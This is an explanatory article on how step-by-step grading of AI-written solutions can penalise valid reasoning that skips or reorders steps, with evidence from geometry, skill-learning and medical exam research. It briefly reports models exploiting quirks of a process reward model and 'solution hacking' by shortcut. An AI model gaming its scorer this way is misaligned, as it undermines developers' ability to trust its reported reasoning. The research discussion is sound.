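# When step-by-step grading marks down expert reasoning that skips or reorders steps

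## How a correct solution can lose marks for its steps

Developers train and test AI systems partly by grading the solutions those systems write. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision, also called step-level supervision, gives feedback on the individual steps, as a teacher does when marking a student's working.

The usual argument for grading steps is that wrong reasoning sometimes produces a right answer, and checking only the answer rewards it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label each step of model-written solutions to high-school mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 of these step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. When the PRM chose from 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 test problems,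 its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers chose less well at every sample size. The two training sets were not directly comparable, but a smaller, controlled comparison also favored training on step labels.

Tasks with no single answer to check are commonly graded with a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score a whole response. For a mathematical proof, the rubric is called a marking scheme. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the overall score is usually the sum of the points for the criteria that the response satisfies. Language models now write many of these rubrics as well as applying them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), includes one system that derives its criteria from an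 expert's answer or another strong reference, and another that derives them from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. The prompt for rubric writing in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and includes a warning that the reference answer is ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive". The warning is needed because criteria drawn from one good answer tend to describe that answer.

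Step scores have three main uses, and Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) try a single PRM in all of them in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. The scores can locate the first mistake in a solution (evaluation), help choose among many sampled solutions to one problem (selection), or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever scores well. The harm from an unfair mark depends on the use. If a PRM passes over a sound solution but picks another sound one, little is lost. In evaluation, the same mark understates what a system can do, and in training it teaches the system to stop writing that way. Training also demands the most of the grader. When Gadetsky and colleagues used a PRM built from human step labels as the reward for one 7-billion-parameter model, the run collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, as the model learned to exploit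 quirks of the scorer.

### One sum, four solutions

Take the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99, which comes to 2,500.

A full solution pairs the 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99, working from the outside in. Each pair, such as 1 and 99 or 3 and 97, adds up to 100. There are 25 pairs, so the total is 25 × 100 = 2,500.

One solution reads, in full, "50 odd numbers, so 50 squared, 2500." The writer knows that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but doesn't state this theorem.

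Another writer starts with that theorem, applies it to get 50², and then proves it by showing that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². This writer counts the terms last.

Another student, asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, guesses from a pattern. The student works out 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, notices that all three results are squares, and writes down 50 squared.

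Outcome supervision gives everyone full marks, but a step grader may not, especially one given the pairing solution as a reference solution (a correct solution, though not necessarily the only one). The short solution has a skipped step, an intermediate inference that it relies on but leaves unwritten. The theorem-first solution has reordered steps, which come in an unexpected order but preserve every logical dependency, since the theorem's proof does not use the sum up to 99. Both also use squares instead of pairs, a method the reference solution does not list. Skipped steps, reordered steps and unlisted methods occur wherever skilled people are graded step by step, in geometry and medicine as much as in machine learning. Taking marks off valid work for any of them is undercrediting, unless the task required the missing part. The opposite error is overcrediting, such as giving the guesser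 full marks for reasoning.

### Four questions behind one mark

A grader may mark a step "incorrect" because it is invalid, because the written solution doesn't justify it, because this particular grader can't check it, or because it doesn't match the expected path. The reasoning is wrong only in the first case.

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from what is given or already established, whether or not the writer gives the reason. "So 50 squared" is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes validity from coherence, which is whether the earlier steps supply what the current one needs. Deleting a step from a correct solution makes the next step incoherent, but that step stays valid because a reader could still deduce it. Researchers often create incoherent examples by shuffling the steps of a correct solution. So a grader who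 treats coherence as part of correctness will mark down skipped or reordered steps even when the solution has no mistakes. Coherence is also partly subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team annotated as necessary and another as unnecessary.

A step is justified if it is valid and its written text gives the intended reader enough to see that it follows. For a mathematician, "50 odd numbers, so 50 squared" is enough, but a twelve-year-old who has never met the theorem needs more explanation. Designers of proof graders have to choose an intended reader, and they choose differently. The grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) accepts routine algebra that a competent reader could fill in and standard theorems cited without proof. It flags a gap only if the rest of the proof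 depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The short solution passes under that policy because its missing proof takes one line.

A correct solution that skips steps would probably lose marks under the scale that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier awards 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. The score feeds into the reward for the model that writes the proofs. This severity is defensible, because strangers have to check a proof, and a model that learns to omit details may omit ones that matter. But a proof with a small mistake and a correct proof with missing details can both get 0.5, so the score does not distinguish them for the model in training.

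Whether a step can be checked depends on the grader. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used language models both to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and to check the solutions. Their checker separates critical errors, which break the chain of logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. It ignores everything that relies on a critical error, but after a gap it assumes the conclusion and continues checking. The verifier prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same two categories in the same words. Huang and Yang found that their checker seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps "only slightly beyond trivial statements", which no mathematician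 would call gaps. They concede that some readers see a minor gap where others see a concise argument. These are their impressions from long use of the checker, and they give no error rates.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking steps mechanically where possible, by redoing the arithmetic or running the proof through a proof checker, rather than judging whether they seem plausible. This works for 50 × 50 = 2,500, but not for the inference marked by "so" in the short solution, unless the checker can find the theorem behind it.

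Some graders deliberately measure whether a solution follows the expected path. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step's contribution to reaching the right answer its utility, and one way to measure utility is to check whether the step follows a known solution. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, a grader can check whether 5 + 7 = 12 belongs to a correct solution. This is reasonable in a small puzzle, where someone could list every solution. But *Measuring AI Reasoning* points out that most reasoning problems have many possible solution paths. A grader with only one path for comparison would find no pairs in the theorem-first solution and might conclude that its writer had gone wrong.

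### The expert and the guesser

The hardest case is when an expert and a guesser write the same solution. An expert who recalls that the first n odd numbers sum to n² and a guesser who only noticed that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 may both write "50 odd numbers, so 50 squared, 2500." A grader who sees only the text has to give them the same mark. A tolerant policy passes both, which gives the guesser too much credit, while a strict one marks both down, which gives the expert too little.

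The guesser was lucky, because the same habit fails on other patterns. For example, suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line. The largest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but six points give 31 instead of 32. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists this habit, asserting that a rule holds after testing a few small values, among the ways bad reasoning reaches a right answer. The habit can work when the true solutions all happen to lie in the range the solver tried.

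In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) try to detect what they call solution hacking, where a model reaches the right answer but replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut. They don't treat a method as a hack just because it is unlisted. A solver can cite an established theorem if it is an allowed input and correctly applied, but asserting a formula as "known" where the solver should derive it is a hack. The difference depends on the step's role in the problem. If the sum of the first 50 odd numbers is a small calculation inside a larger exercise, anyone can write "so 50 squared". If the exercise is to show that such sums are squares, that line assumes what the solver has to prove, and even an expert deserves to lose the marks.

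This distinction is hard to draw in practice. Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three language models agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. The panel flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that the experts considered clean (17%) and missed 40 of the 103 that they considered hacked (39%), so it gave some solutions too little credit and others too much. Only one expert labeled each solution, so some of the disagreement may be the expert's error. The researchers also deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so the 75.4% agreement rate may not hold for ordinary work.

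The short solution would be better with the clause "because the first n odd numbers add up to n²". A grader could then check a definite claim instead of guessing what lay behind the word "so". The clause would not expose the guesser, who could write it with equal confidence. That matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the solver will cope with the circle problem, though perhaps very little if they only need a correct solution.

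### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step of a solution, with scores between 0 and 1 in the definition that *VersaPRM* (2025) gives. To rank whole solutions, a developer needs a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number, which is called aggregation. The combined score can be the minimum, the product or the mean of the step scores. The figures below are invented for illustration.

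| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Three steps: 0.97, 0.97, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Twenty steps, each 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The ten-step solution beats the three-step one under every rule. If its writer spreads the same argument over twenty steps and each still scores 0.97, the minimum and the mean don't change, but the product drops to 0.54, so the three-step solution wins under the product rule. That ranking flips at the fourteenth step. A real PRM might also change its scores when the writer inserts steps, but the ranking reverses here even though every step scores the same as before.

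Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on why the PRM gave the step 0.70. If the step contains a real error, the product has ranked a flawed solution above a careful one. If the step is a sound leap, such as "so 50 squared", the product is right to rank the expert's solution higher, and the minimum and the mean are wrong to rank it last. Under the minimum, one low-scoring leap determines the whole score. Under the mean, a leap lowers the score more in a short solution than in a long one. A single 0.70 lowers the average by 0.09 in three steps but by less than 0.03 in ten. None of the three rules reliably favours shorter solutions.

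Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores because they wanted the probability that every step is correct. They noticed that the product was slightly biased against longer solutions, but taking the minimum score worked about as well (77.6%, against 78.2% for the product). *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean but uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. That reasoning is right about errors but less convincing about low scores, which can also come from an unfamiliar step.

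Some developers use only the last step's score. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), this suits PRMs whose scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while the product or minimum of all the step scores suits PRMs whose scores mean "this step is correct". But Gadetsky and colleagues, who define their scores as step correctness, found that using the last step's score worked marginally better than using the product.

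Accuracy figures can hide how much the choice of rule matters. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) took one PRM's step scores for 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best solution twice, once by the product of the scores and once by their geometric mean. For a solution with k steps, the geometric mean is the k-th root of the product, which removes the automatic penalty for length. On 500 harder mathematics problems, the product's choice was right 372 times and the geometric mean's 369 times, a difference well within chance. But the two rules chose different solutions on 216 problems, and on 149 of those both choices had the right answer.

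## Geometry experts who skip steps, and language models trained to do so

Psychologists have recorded real experts doing much the same thing as the imaginary expert who writes "so 50 squared." Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, analyzed 12 transcripts of skilled people thinking aloud as they proved geometry theorems. The five participants were two graduate students in mathematics, two psychology researchers with long experience of geometry, and a high school geometry teacher. Four of them solved one problem each, and the fifth solved eight.

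Most earlier computer models of geometry proved theorems by applying one definition, postulate or theorem after another. Koedinger and Anderson were surprised to find that their experts skipped many of these textbook steps while looking for a proof, although they used them when they wrote down or explained the finished proof.

### A seven-step proof planned in two steps

One problem shows a triangle ABC with a point D on side AC. Angle ADB is a right angle, and BD bisects angle ABC. The task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. The full proof has seven steps, and one expert's plan contained two of them.

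| Full proof | Reason | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AC is perpendicular to BD | Angle ADB is a right angle | "Perpendicular on both sides" |
| 2. Angles ADB and CDB are equal | Perpendicular lines form equal adjacent angles | Skipped |
| 3. Angles ABD and CBD are equal | BD bisects angle ABC | Skipped |
| 4. BD equals itself | The triangles share this side | Skipped |
| 5. Triangles ABD and CBD are congruent | Two angles and the side between them match | "We're done" |
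| 6. AD = DC | Corresponding sides of congruent triangles | Skipped |
| 7. D is the midpoint of AC | Definition of a midpoint | Skipped |

The expert said "we're done" after 13 seconds, before he had looked at what he was supposed to prove. When he then explained his solution to the experimenter, he mentioned the shared side, said that the triangles were congruent and that "we can determine anything from there", and read the goal for the first time. Koedinger and Anderson inferred from this explanation that "we're done" meant he had seen the congruent triangles. He also recorded some of his thinking on the diagram instead of putting it into words. For example, he marked the two halves of the bisected angle, although the researchers counted step 3 as skipped.

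Koedinger and Anderson reproduced this kind of planning in a computer simulation, the Diagram Configuration model (DC). Its central idea is that an expert sees a diagram as a few familiar shapes, which psychologists call perceptual chunks, instead of many separate lines and angles. For each shape, DC stores a schema containing a statement about the whole shape, several statements about its parts, and a list of the part-statements that are enough to prove all the others.

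One schema covers two triangles that share a side. Its statement about the whole is that the triangles are congruent, and its five part-statements are that two pairs of sides and three pairs of angles are equal. Six combinations of two part-statements are each enough to prove congruence, and once DC has one of them, it treats everything in the schema as proved. Another schema covers two perpendicular lines. Its part-statements are that the angle on one side is right, that the angle on the other side is right, and that the two angles are equal, and any one of these is enough to prove the rest.

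DC first identifies the shapes in the diagram, then reads the givens and the goal, and finally searches for schemas it can prove. In this problem, the right angle at ADB proves the schema for perpendicular lines, which also establishes that angles ADB and CDB are equal. DC reads the second given, that BD bisects angle ABC, as meaning that angles ABD and CBD are equal. Those two equalities are enough to prove the triangle schema, which includes AD = DC. DC needs no separate step for the shared side, because that side is part of the shape. The model also explains how the expert could finish before reading the goal. By then he knew that every statement about the shapes in the diagram was true, so it didn't matter which one he had to prove.

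Planning with shapes also requires much less searching. For one of the harder problems, the shortest textbook proof has seven steps. Koedinger and Anderson estimated that trying every one-step continuation, then every two-step continuation, and so on, would mean visiting more than a million states before finding it. With DC's schemas, the shortest solution has three steps, and the same kind of search visits at most eight states.

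Koedinger and Anderson then compared the predictions of their model, DC, with all 12 transcripts. DC predicted that experts would mention the statements about whole shapes and skip most of the others. The final proofs contained 97 steps, and the experts skipped more than half of them while planning. DC's predictions were correct for 80 of the 97 steps. This is good evidence of a pattern in what these experts skipped, though it comes from only five people, one of whom produced eight of the 12 transcripts. The researchers had also built the model from verbal reports, so the comparison is not a fully independent test.

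### How people learn to skip steps

The standard explanation of step skipping at the time came from Anderson himself. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) described a skill as a set of if-then rules called productions. A beginner knows facts about the task and has to work out at each point how to use them. With practice, the facts become part of the rules, and a process called composition combines a sequence of rules into one.

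Anderson's example is adding 614, 438 and 683 by hand. In the right-hand column, a beginner starts with 4, moves to the 8, recalls that 4 + 8 = 12, moves to the 3, gets 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Composition could merge moving to the next digit and adding it into one rule, and further practice could merge several such rules. The adder would then go from 4, 8 and 3 to 15 without an intermediate total. Anderson also cites an older observation that people talk themselves through a task less as they get better at it. A practiced person's transcript therefore has fewer steps, because the person takes fewer steps and talks through fewer of those they take.

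Composition doesn't explain the geometry experts' step-skipping well. It can merge any two rules that often follow each other, so it gives no reason for experts to keep the statements about whole shapes and drop the rest. It should also leave the original rules intact, since people still need them to write out a proof, but the experts could not always fill in the skipped steps immediately. Koedinger and Anderson concluded that the experts had learned to see the problem differently rather than compressed the textbook steps.

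They also considered whether experts plan with simplified rules that ignore some of the conditions. Such rules would sometimes lead to statements that nobody could prove, but the experts' plans never did, and every shortcut in the transcripts was a valid step.

To watch step-skipping develop from the beginning, Stephen Blessing and Anderson needed a task that nobody had practiced. In *How People Learn to Skip Steps* (1996), they used one called Symbol Fun. *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples* (Blessing, 1996) describes the task. Each problem is a string of unfamiliar symbols, which the learner transforms line by line until one particular symbol stands alone on the left, like x in a solved equation. In algebraic notation, a typical problem starts with −x + A = B, continues with −x = B − A and ends with x = B + A. The rules resemble those of algebra but are not the same, since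 algebra would give x = A − B.

Blessing and Anderson used what learners said as they worked to distinguish two kinds of skipping. A learner first stops writing a step but still performs it mentally, which they called overt skipping. With more practice, the learner may stop performing the step altogether, which they called covert skipping. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) cite the same work for the finding that learners stop mentioning the examples they learned from. Taatgen and Wallach cite it for sudden jumps in performance, which they take as evidence that people had acquired new rules instead of just applying the old ones faster.

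Overt and covert skipping look the same on paper. A grader who sees −x + A = B followed directly by x = B + A can't tell whether the writer worked out the middle line, and doesn't need to know to judge whether the answer follows. The difference matters if the grader asks for the missing line, because someone who went straight to the answer has to reconstruct it, while someone who has just worked it out can write it down.

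Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, tested whether people who become fluent at individual steps start combining them. In the study, 26 undergraduates each solved 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half had to leave out the intermediate line from the start. The others wrote it out for the first 48 problems and then had to leave it out. After every 24 problems, the researchers showed the students 54 pairs of lines and asked whether the second line followed from the first. In half of the pairs, a line was missing in between.

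The students who wrote every line were at a growing disadvantage on the pairs with a missing line as the experiment went on, even after they had started leaving out the line themselves. They should have coped well with those pairs if they had been combining steps in their heads, so Blessing and Dronek concluded that these students had never skipped the step mentally, and attributed this to *Einstellung*, the tendency to persist with a familiar method. When each step is already easy, combining them may bring too little benefit to be worth the effort. The experiment was small and the result only narrowly reached statistical significance, but it suggests that a person can be fluent without skipping steps, and that a rule requiring every line may influence how people think as well as what they write.

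People can also skip steps long before they are experts. *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems* reviews five studies in which students skipped steps in their written solutions after only about 25 minutes of learning. Anderson estimated that reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes 100 hours or more of practice. So a grader should not treat a short solution as proof of either expertise or carelessness.

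### Working forward and working backward

Experts may also take steps in a different order from novices. Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon compared the two groups on physics problems in a 1980 paper in *Science*. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, they found that experts work forward from the given quantities, while novices work backward from the unknown quantity.

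Hambrick gives the example of a block sliding down a slope. The problem states the slope's length l, its angle x and the coefficient of friction y, and asks for the block's speed v at the bottom. An expert first uses the angle and the friction to find the acceleration, a = g(sin x − y cos x), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the block starts from rest, its speed is then v = √(2al). A novice starts with v = √(2al), notices that a is unknown, and looks for an equation that gives it.

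Both solvers use the same two equations and get the same answer. The novice's written solution reorders the steps, which is sound as long as it derives the value of a somewhere. A grader whose reference solution runs forward might mark the novice down for using a before finding it. If the reference solution runs backward, the same grader might ask why the expert is calculating an acceleration that the question never mentions. The expert's version may also leave out an equation. According to Hambrick, experts tend to mention the quantity they are substituting, such as a, but not the equation that produced it. A grader who expects the equation will mark that step as unjustified even when the value is right.

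The geometry expert worked forward too, since he read the goal last. But the evidence on physics novices is less clear. In *How Novices Solve Physics Problems*, Scanlon and O'Shea (1982) called the difference between forward and backward working the most contentious one in the literature. They recorded the speech and handwriting of seven adult students who had just completed three weeks of elementary mechanics. They did not see the students work backward. The students mostly began by writing down the equations they knew. Scanlon and O'Shea suggested that experts may work forward because they are confident they can solve the problem. If so, the order in which someone works depends partly on how hard the problem is for that person, and is a poor measure of skill in general.

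Much of the apparent disorder in experts' reasoning comes from comparing it with a list of textbook steps. An observer with such a list might conclude that experts are less systematic than beginners, because they skip steps and change the order. The expert's plan for the geometry proof is missing five of the seven textbook steps. Described in terms of DC's schemas, the plan is short and complete, and the model predicts most of the steps that he and the other experts left out. In physics, *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes two computer models, one for more competent solvers and one for less competent ones. The models accounted well for the order in which people applied physics principles. The two groups chose principles by different strategies, but both were systematic.

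Several of the weaker students in Scanlon and O'Shea's study followed a fixed routine, such as always drawing a diagram or writing down every equation they knew. The researchers thought the students used these routines to cope with problems they did not understand. The better students went back to check their work, tried several approaches and changed direction when something wasn't working. A grader who rewarded sticking to a procedure could therefore have preferred the weaker students. The same problem arises when examiners score experienced doctors with checklists. Seven students are too few to establish a general rule, and none of them was an expert, but their behavior is a reason not to count a change of direction as a mistake.

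### Planning aloud and writing up

The experts in the geometry study skipped steps while they were planning, then filled them in when they explained or wrote up their solutions. A teacher who marked the finished proofs against the seven-step version would have found most of the expected steps. The study therefore supports the conclusion that a grader who compares an expert's working with textbook steps will find gaps in it even when every inference is valid, but not that step-by-step grading marks down experts' finished proofs.

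This distinction matters for language models because developers can grade different kinds of text. Lightman and colleagues' labelers marked solutions that a model had written out step by step, like a student's written proof. A grader might instead score the working a model produces before its final answer, where false starts and unexplained jumps are expected. Rules that suit a finished proof would be too strict for that text, as they would have been for the geometry expert's 13-second plan. One remedy is to let the model plan in any form and then grade a separate write-up. Designers of tutoring software, some of whom built on the geometry research, have had to decide how much of their planning students must write down.

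If a write-up is still missing a step, the grader can ask for it. The guesser who wrote "so 50 squared" could easily cite the theorem, but would have to do real mathematics to prove it. A guesser who then produced a correct proof would deserve credit for the proof, though not necessarily for having known it earlier. How quickly someone supplies the step is a less reliable sign, since even the geometry experts sometimes needed time to fill in steps they had skipped.

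Complete steps can mislead a reader who wants to know how the solver thought. If the DC model is right, the geometry expert recognized two triangles with a common side without separately considering that BD equals itself, and only later supplied that textbook reason. His written proof is correct, but it would then be an inaccurate account of how he found it. The inaccuracy doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a lot to a researcher who reads a language model's steps as a record of its reasoning, because a demand for complete steps may produce a tidy account written afterwards.

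### Language models trained to skip steps

Blessing and Dronek told students to leave out a line and then tested how they coped. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on language models. They trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) to skip steps and compared their accuracy before and after. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is best read as an early test of the idea.

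The researchers used three tasks. One was an artificial algebra modeled on Blessing and Anderson's, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the variables and operators. Another was adding numbers digit by digit. In the third, the model received a starting direction and a list of turns and had to work out the final direction. The training problems were short, with at most seven variables, three-digit numbers or ten turns. Some test problems were much longer, with up to 14 variables, seven-digit numbers or 30 turns, to test whether the models could apply what they had learned to longer problems.

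The researchers first trained the model on complete solutions, each paired with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps." They then asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. In ordinary algebraic notation, a full solution of A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 moves D/F to the right-hand side and then divides by C, A and B in separate steps. A two-step solution moves D/F and then does all three divisions at once. The researchers kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained the model again. They did this for five rounds, and after each round they also trained a separate model on the mixed solutions without any instruction about the number of steps, which left the number of steps up to the model.

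At first the models were bad at skipping steps. In the artificial algebra, Llama 2 used the requested number of steps more than 99% of the time, but only 8% of its answers were right when it had to skip one step, and fewer than 3% when it had to skip two. Those few successes were enough to start the process, and eventually the model produced correct shortened solutions for more than 90% of the problems. On the other two tasks, a model trained only on full solutions almost never kept to a lower number of steps, so the researchers had to add shortened examples, which they made by leaving out steps or merging neighboring ones.

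The table compares Llama 2 trained only on full solutions with the model after five rounds. On short problems like those in training, accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

| Task | Average steps, short problems | Accuracy, longer problems | Accuracy, longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial algebra | 3.19 → 2.43 | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
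| Directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

Phi-3-mini improved on the longer and the longest problems in all three tasks. On the longest direction problems, for example, its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 73.9%. So learning to skip steps often made the models better at problems beyond their training, and generally did not make them worse. Accuracy on long additions was still very low, though, at 14%.

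Why the models improved is less clear. On the longest direction problems, Llama 2's accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points even though its solutions became no shorter (19.4 steps before, 19.5 after), so saving steps can't explain that gain. The models trained to skip steps had also seen more training material by the end, so Liu and colleagues gave the models trained on full solutions extra passes through their data. The extra passes brought no comparable improvement and sometimes made the results worse. But this comparison does not separate the effect of skipping from the effect of seeing one problem solved in several ways. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Llama 2 got 14.3% of the longest algebra problems right after five rounds in this comparison, whereas its average in the main results was 8.1%.

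The addition task shows most clearly what the models learned to skip. A model trained on full solutions added one digit at a time. Over the five rounds, Llama 2 increasingly added several digits in a single step, and it became more accurate on those larger steps. This looks more like Anderson's composition, in which neighboring steps merge, than like the geometry experts' use of shapes. The resemblance is only in the written steps, which don't show whether the model still performed the smaller additions internally.

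Models trained only on full solutions also skipped steps on long problems, but for a different reason. In the artificial algebra, they often lost track of the problem and wrote too few steps, and their answers were less accurate. As training on shortened solutions progressed, the shorter answers became more accurate. A grader that penalized every missing step would therefore have caught many failures early in training but marked down many skilled solutions later.

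Liu and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping any shortened solution with the right answer. This is outcome supervision, so a wrong shortcut that happened to give the right answer would also pass. The risk is probably small in long addition, where a faulty method seldom produces the right number. It is larger for directions, because a guess among a handful of them will often be right. The filter did not check each shortcut, but the models' success on longer problems suggests that most of the shortcuts were sound.

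Later work has let models decide how much to leave out. In *Skip-Thinking* (2025), researchers trained small models to reason in chunks and skip the unimportant ones. The models answered faster on every dataset. They skipped fewer chunks in complex mathematics than in commonsense questions, because the mathematics required more key information. On one task made up of separate one-step parts, they kept almost everything and ran at about the same speed as models that wrote out all their reasoning. The researchers also describe cases in which leaving out intermediate steps helped a model avoid errors, since each step is another chance to make one.

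## Doctors who score lower on checklists as they gain experience

The geometry experts skipped steps in a laboratory, where nobody was grading them. Doctors also skip steps in graded exams, and researchers have argued for decades about whether this lowers their scores.

The setting is usually an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that Ronald Harden and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Candidates move through timed stations and perform a clinical task at each one. At many stations they interview or examine a simulated patient, someone trained to present the same case to every candidate.

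Examiners score the performance in one of two main ways. A checklist names specific actions, such as asking whether the pain is worse at night, and the examiner marks each one as done or not done. A panel of experts usually agrees on the items, according to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*. With a global rating scale, the examiner judges how well the candidate did, overall or on a few broad aspects of the task. In *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) found that checklists averaged 19 items and global scales averaged six.

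Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, give several good reasons to expect experienced doctors to do badly on checklists. Experienced doctors may recognize a problem automatically, whereas a beginner has to work through it. They gather less information but choose it better, and they may struggle to name the steps that led them to an answer. They may also rely on illness scripts, which are stored patterns of how a disease typically appears, much as the geometry experts relied on familiar shapes. A student who has no idea what is wrong can ask about everything and earn a mark for each question.

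### The 1999 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. They compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents (doctors training in that specialty) and 14 practicing family physicians. Each participant interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. An examiner scored the interviews with a yes-or-no checklist and five 5-point rating scales. Participants gave one diagnosis after two minutes and another at the end.

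The physicians scored higher than the residents and clerks on the rating scales, but lower than both groups on the checklist. Diagnoses became more accurate between the two-minute mark and the end in all three groups, with no significant difference between the groups.

The physicians covered fewer of the listed items, but their diagnoses were not detectably better or worse. This suggests that they could do without some of those items, but it also means that the evidence that they were the more skilled interviewers comes from their years in practice and the examiner's ratings. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

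The cases may also have been too easy to show what the physicians could do. Wood and Pugh point out that the stations were set at the level of clerks. A physician who has seen hundreds of depressed patients may need few questions to recognize a straightforward case, and an examiner using the checklist could not credit skills that only a harder case would require.

In an earlier study, which Wood and Pugh also describe, Hodges and others compared residents with student clerks at eight psychiatry stations. The residents got higher ratings but similar checklist scores. So in these two studies, checklist scores did not distinguish students from residents, and only the practicing physicians scored lower than people with less training.

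A higher global rating doesn't necessarily mean better clinical reasoning. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, used results from 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing examination. In two cases, depression and delirium, one physician completed a checklist while another completed a rating scale, and both rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. The rating scales were more internally consistent (their items agreed better with one another), but their scores correlated most strongly with the ratings of patient interaction. The examiners may therefore have been scoring bedside manner as well as medical skill. If the same thing happened in 1999, the physicians' high ratings show that they were good with patients, a valuable skill but not the one a diagnostic checklist is meant to measure.

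### What experienced doctors do besides asking questions

Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, looked for the difference in the interviews themselves. They videotaped 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians, again in two 15-minute interviews each, and classified every utterance. Participants in all three groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds.

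Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. The physicians used the remaining third of their utterances for other things, including giving information, expressing empathy and summarizing what the patient had told them. An examiner whose checklist only counts questions gives no credit for these.

Summaries are especially useful to a grader. When a doctor tells a patient "so you've been sleeping badly since you lost your job, and you've stopped seeing friends", the patient can correct a mistake, and the examiner can hear how the doctor has interpreted the answers. Adding "because the first n odd numbers add up to n²" to the short solution of the sum likewise shows the grader the reasoning behind it.

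Even so, the groups were more alike than the theory of expertise would suggest. All of them changed topic often, and the only statistically significant difference was in the pattern of summary statements. The researchers recommended supplementing checklists with measures that credit summaries, empathy and the organization of questions. But they also described the patterns they saw as "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification", so even an examiner who knows that experts organize an interview differently has no simple rule for recognizing good organization.

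### Stations where checklist scores rise with training

By 2019, the idea that checklists miss growing expertise had become a doctrine, according to Wood and Pugh, who thought it rested mainly on the two stations from 1999. They tested the idea on internal medicine residents at the University of Ottawa, who take an OSCE in each of their four years of training. The data covered 27 stations from three annual examinations, taken by 73, 85 and 86 residents. An examiner at each station completed a checklist and rating scales, and the researchers converted the scores to a common scale.

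If the doctrine were right, ratings would rise from the first year of training to the fourth while checklist scores stayed flat. Wood and Pugh found that pattern at one station. At 13 others, ratings and checklist scores rose equally, and the remaining stations showed neither pattern.

Scores differed by year of training at 10 of the 12 structured oral stations, where candidates show how they would gather information, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment. They differed at only three of the 12 physical examination stations and none of the three communication stations. Wood and Pugh suggest that residents learn many examination skills early and improve little afterwards.

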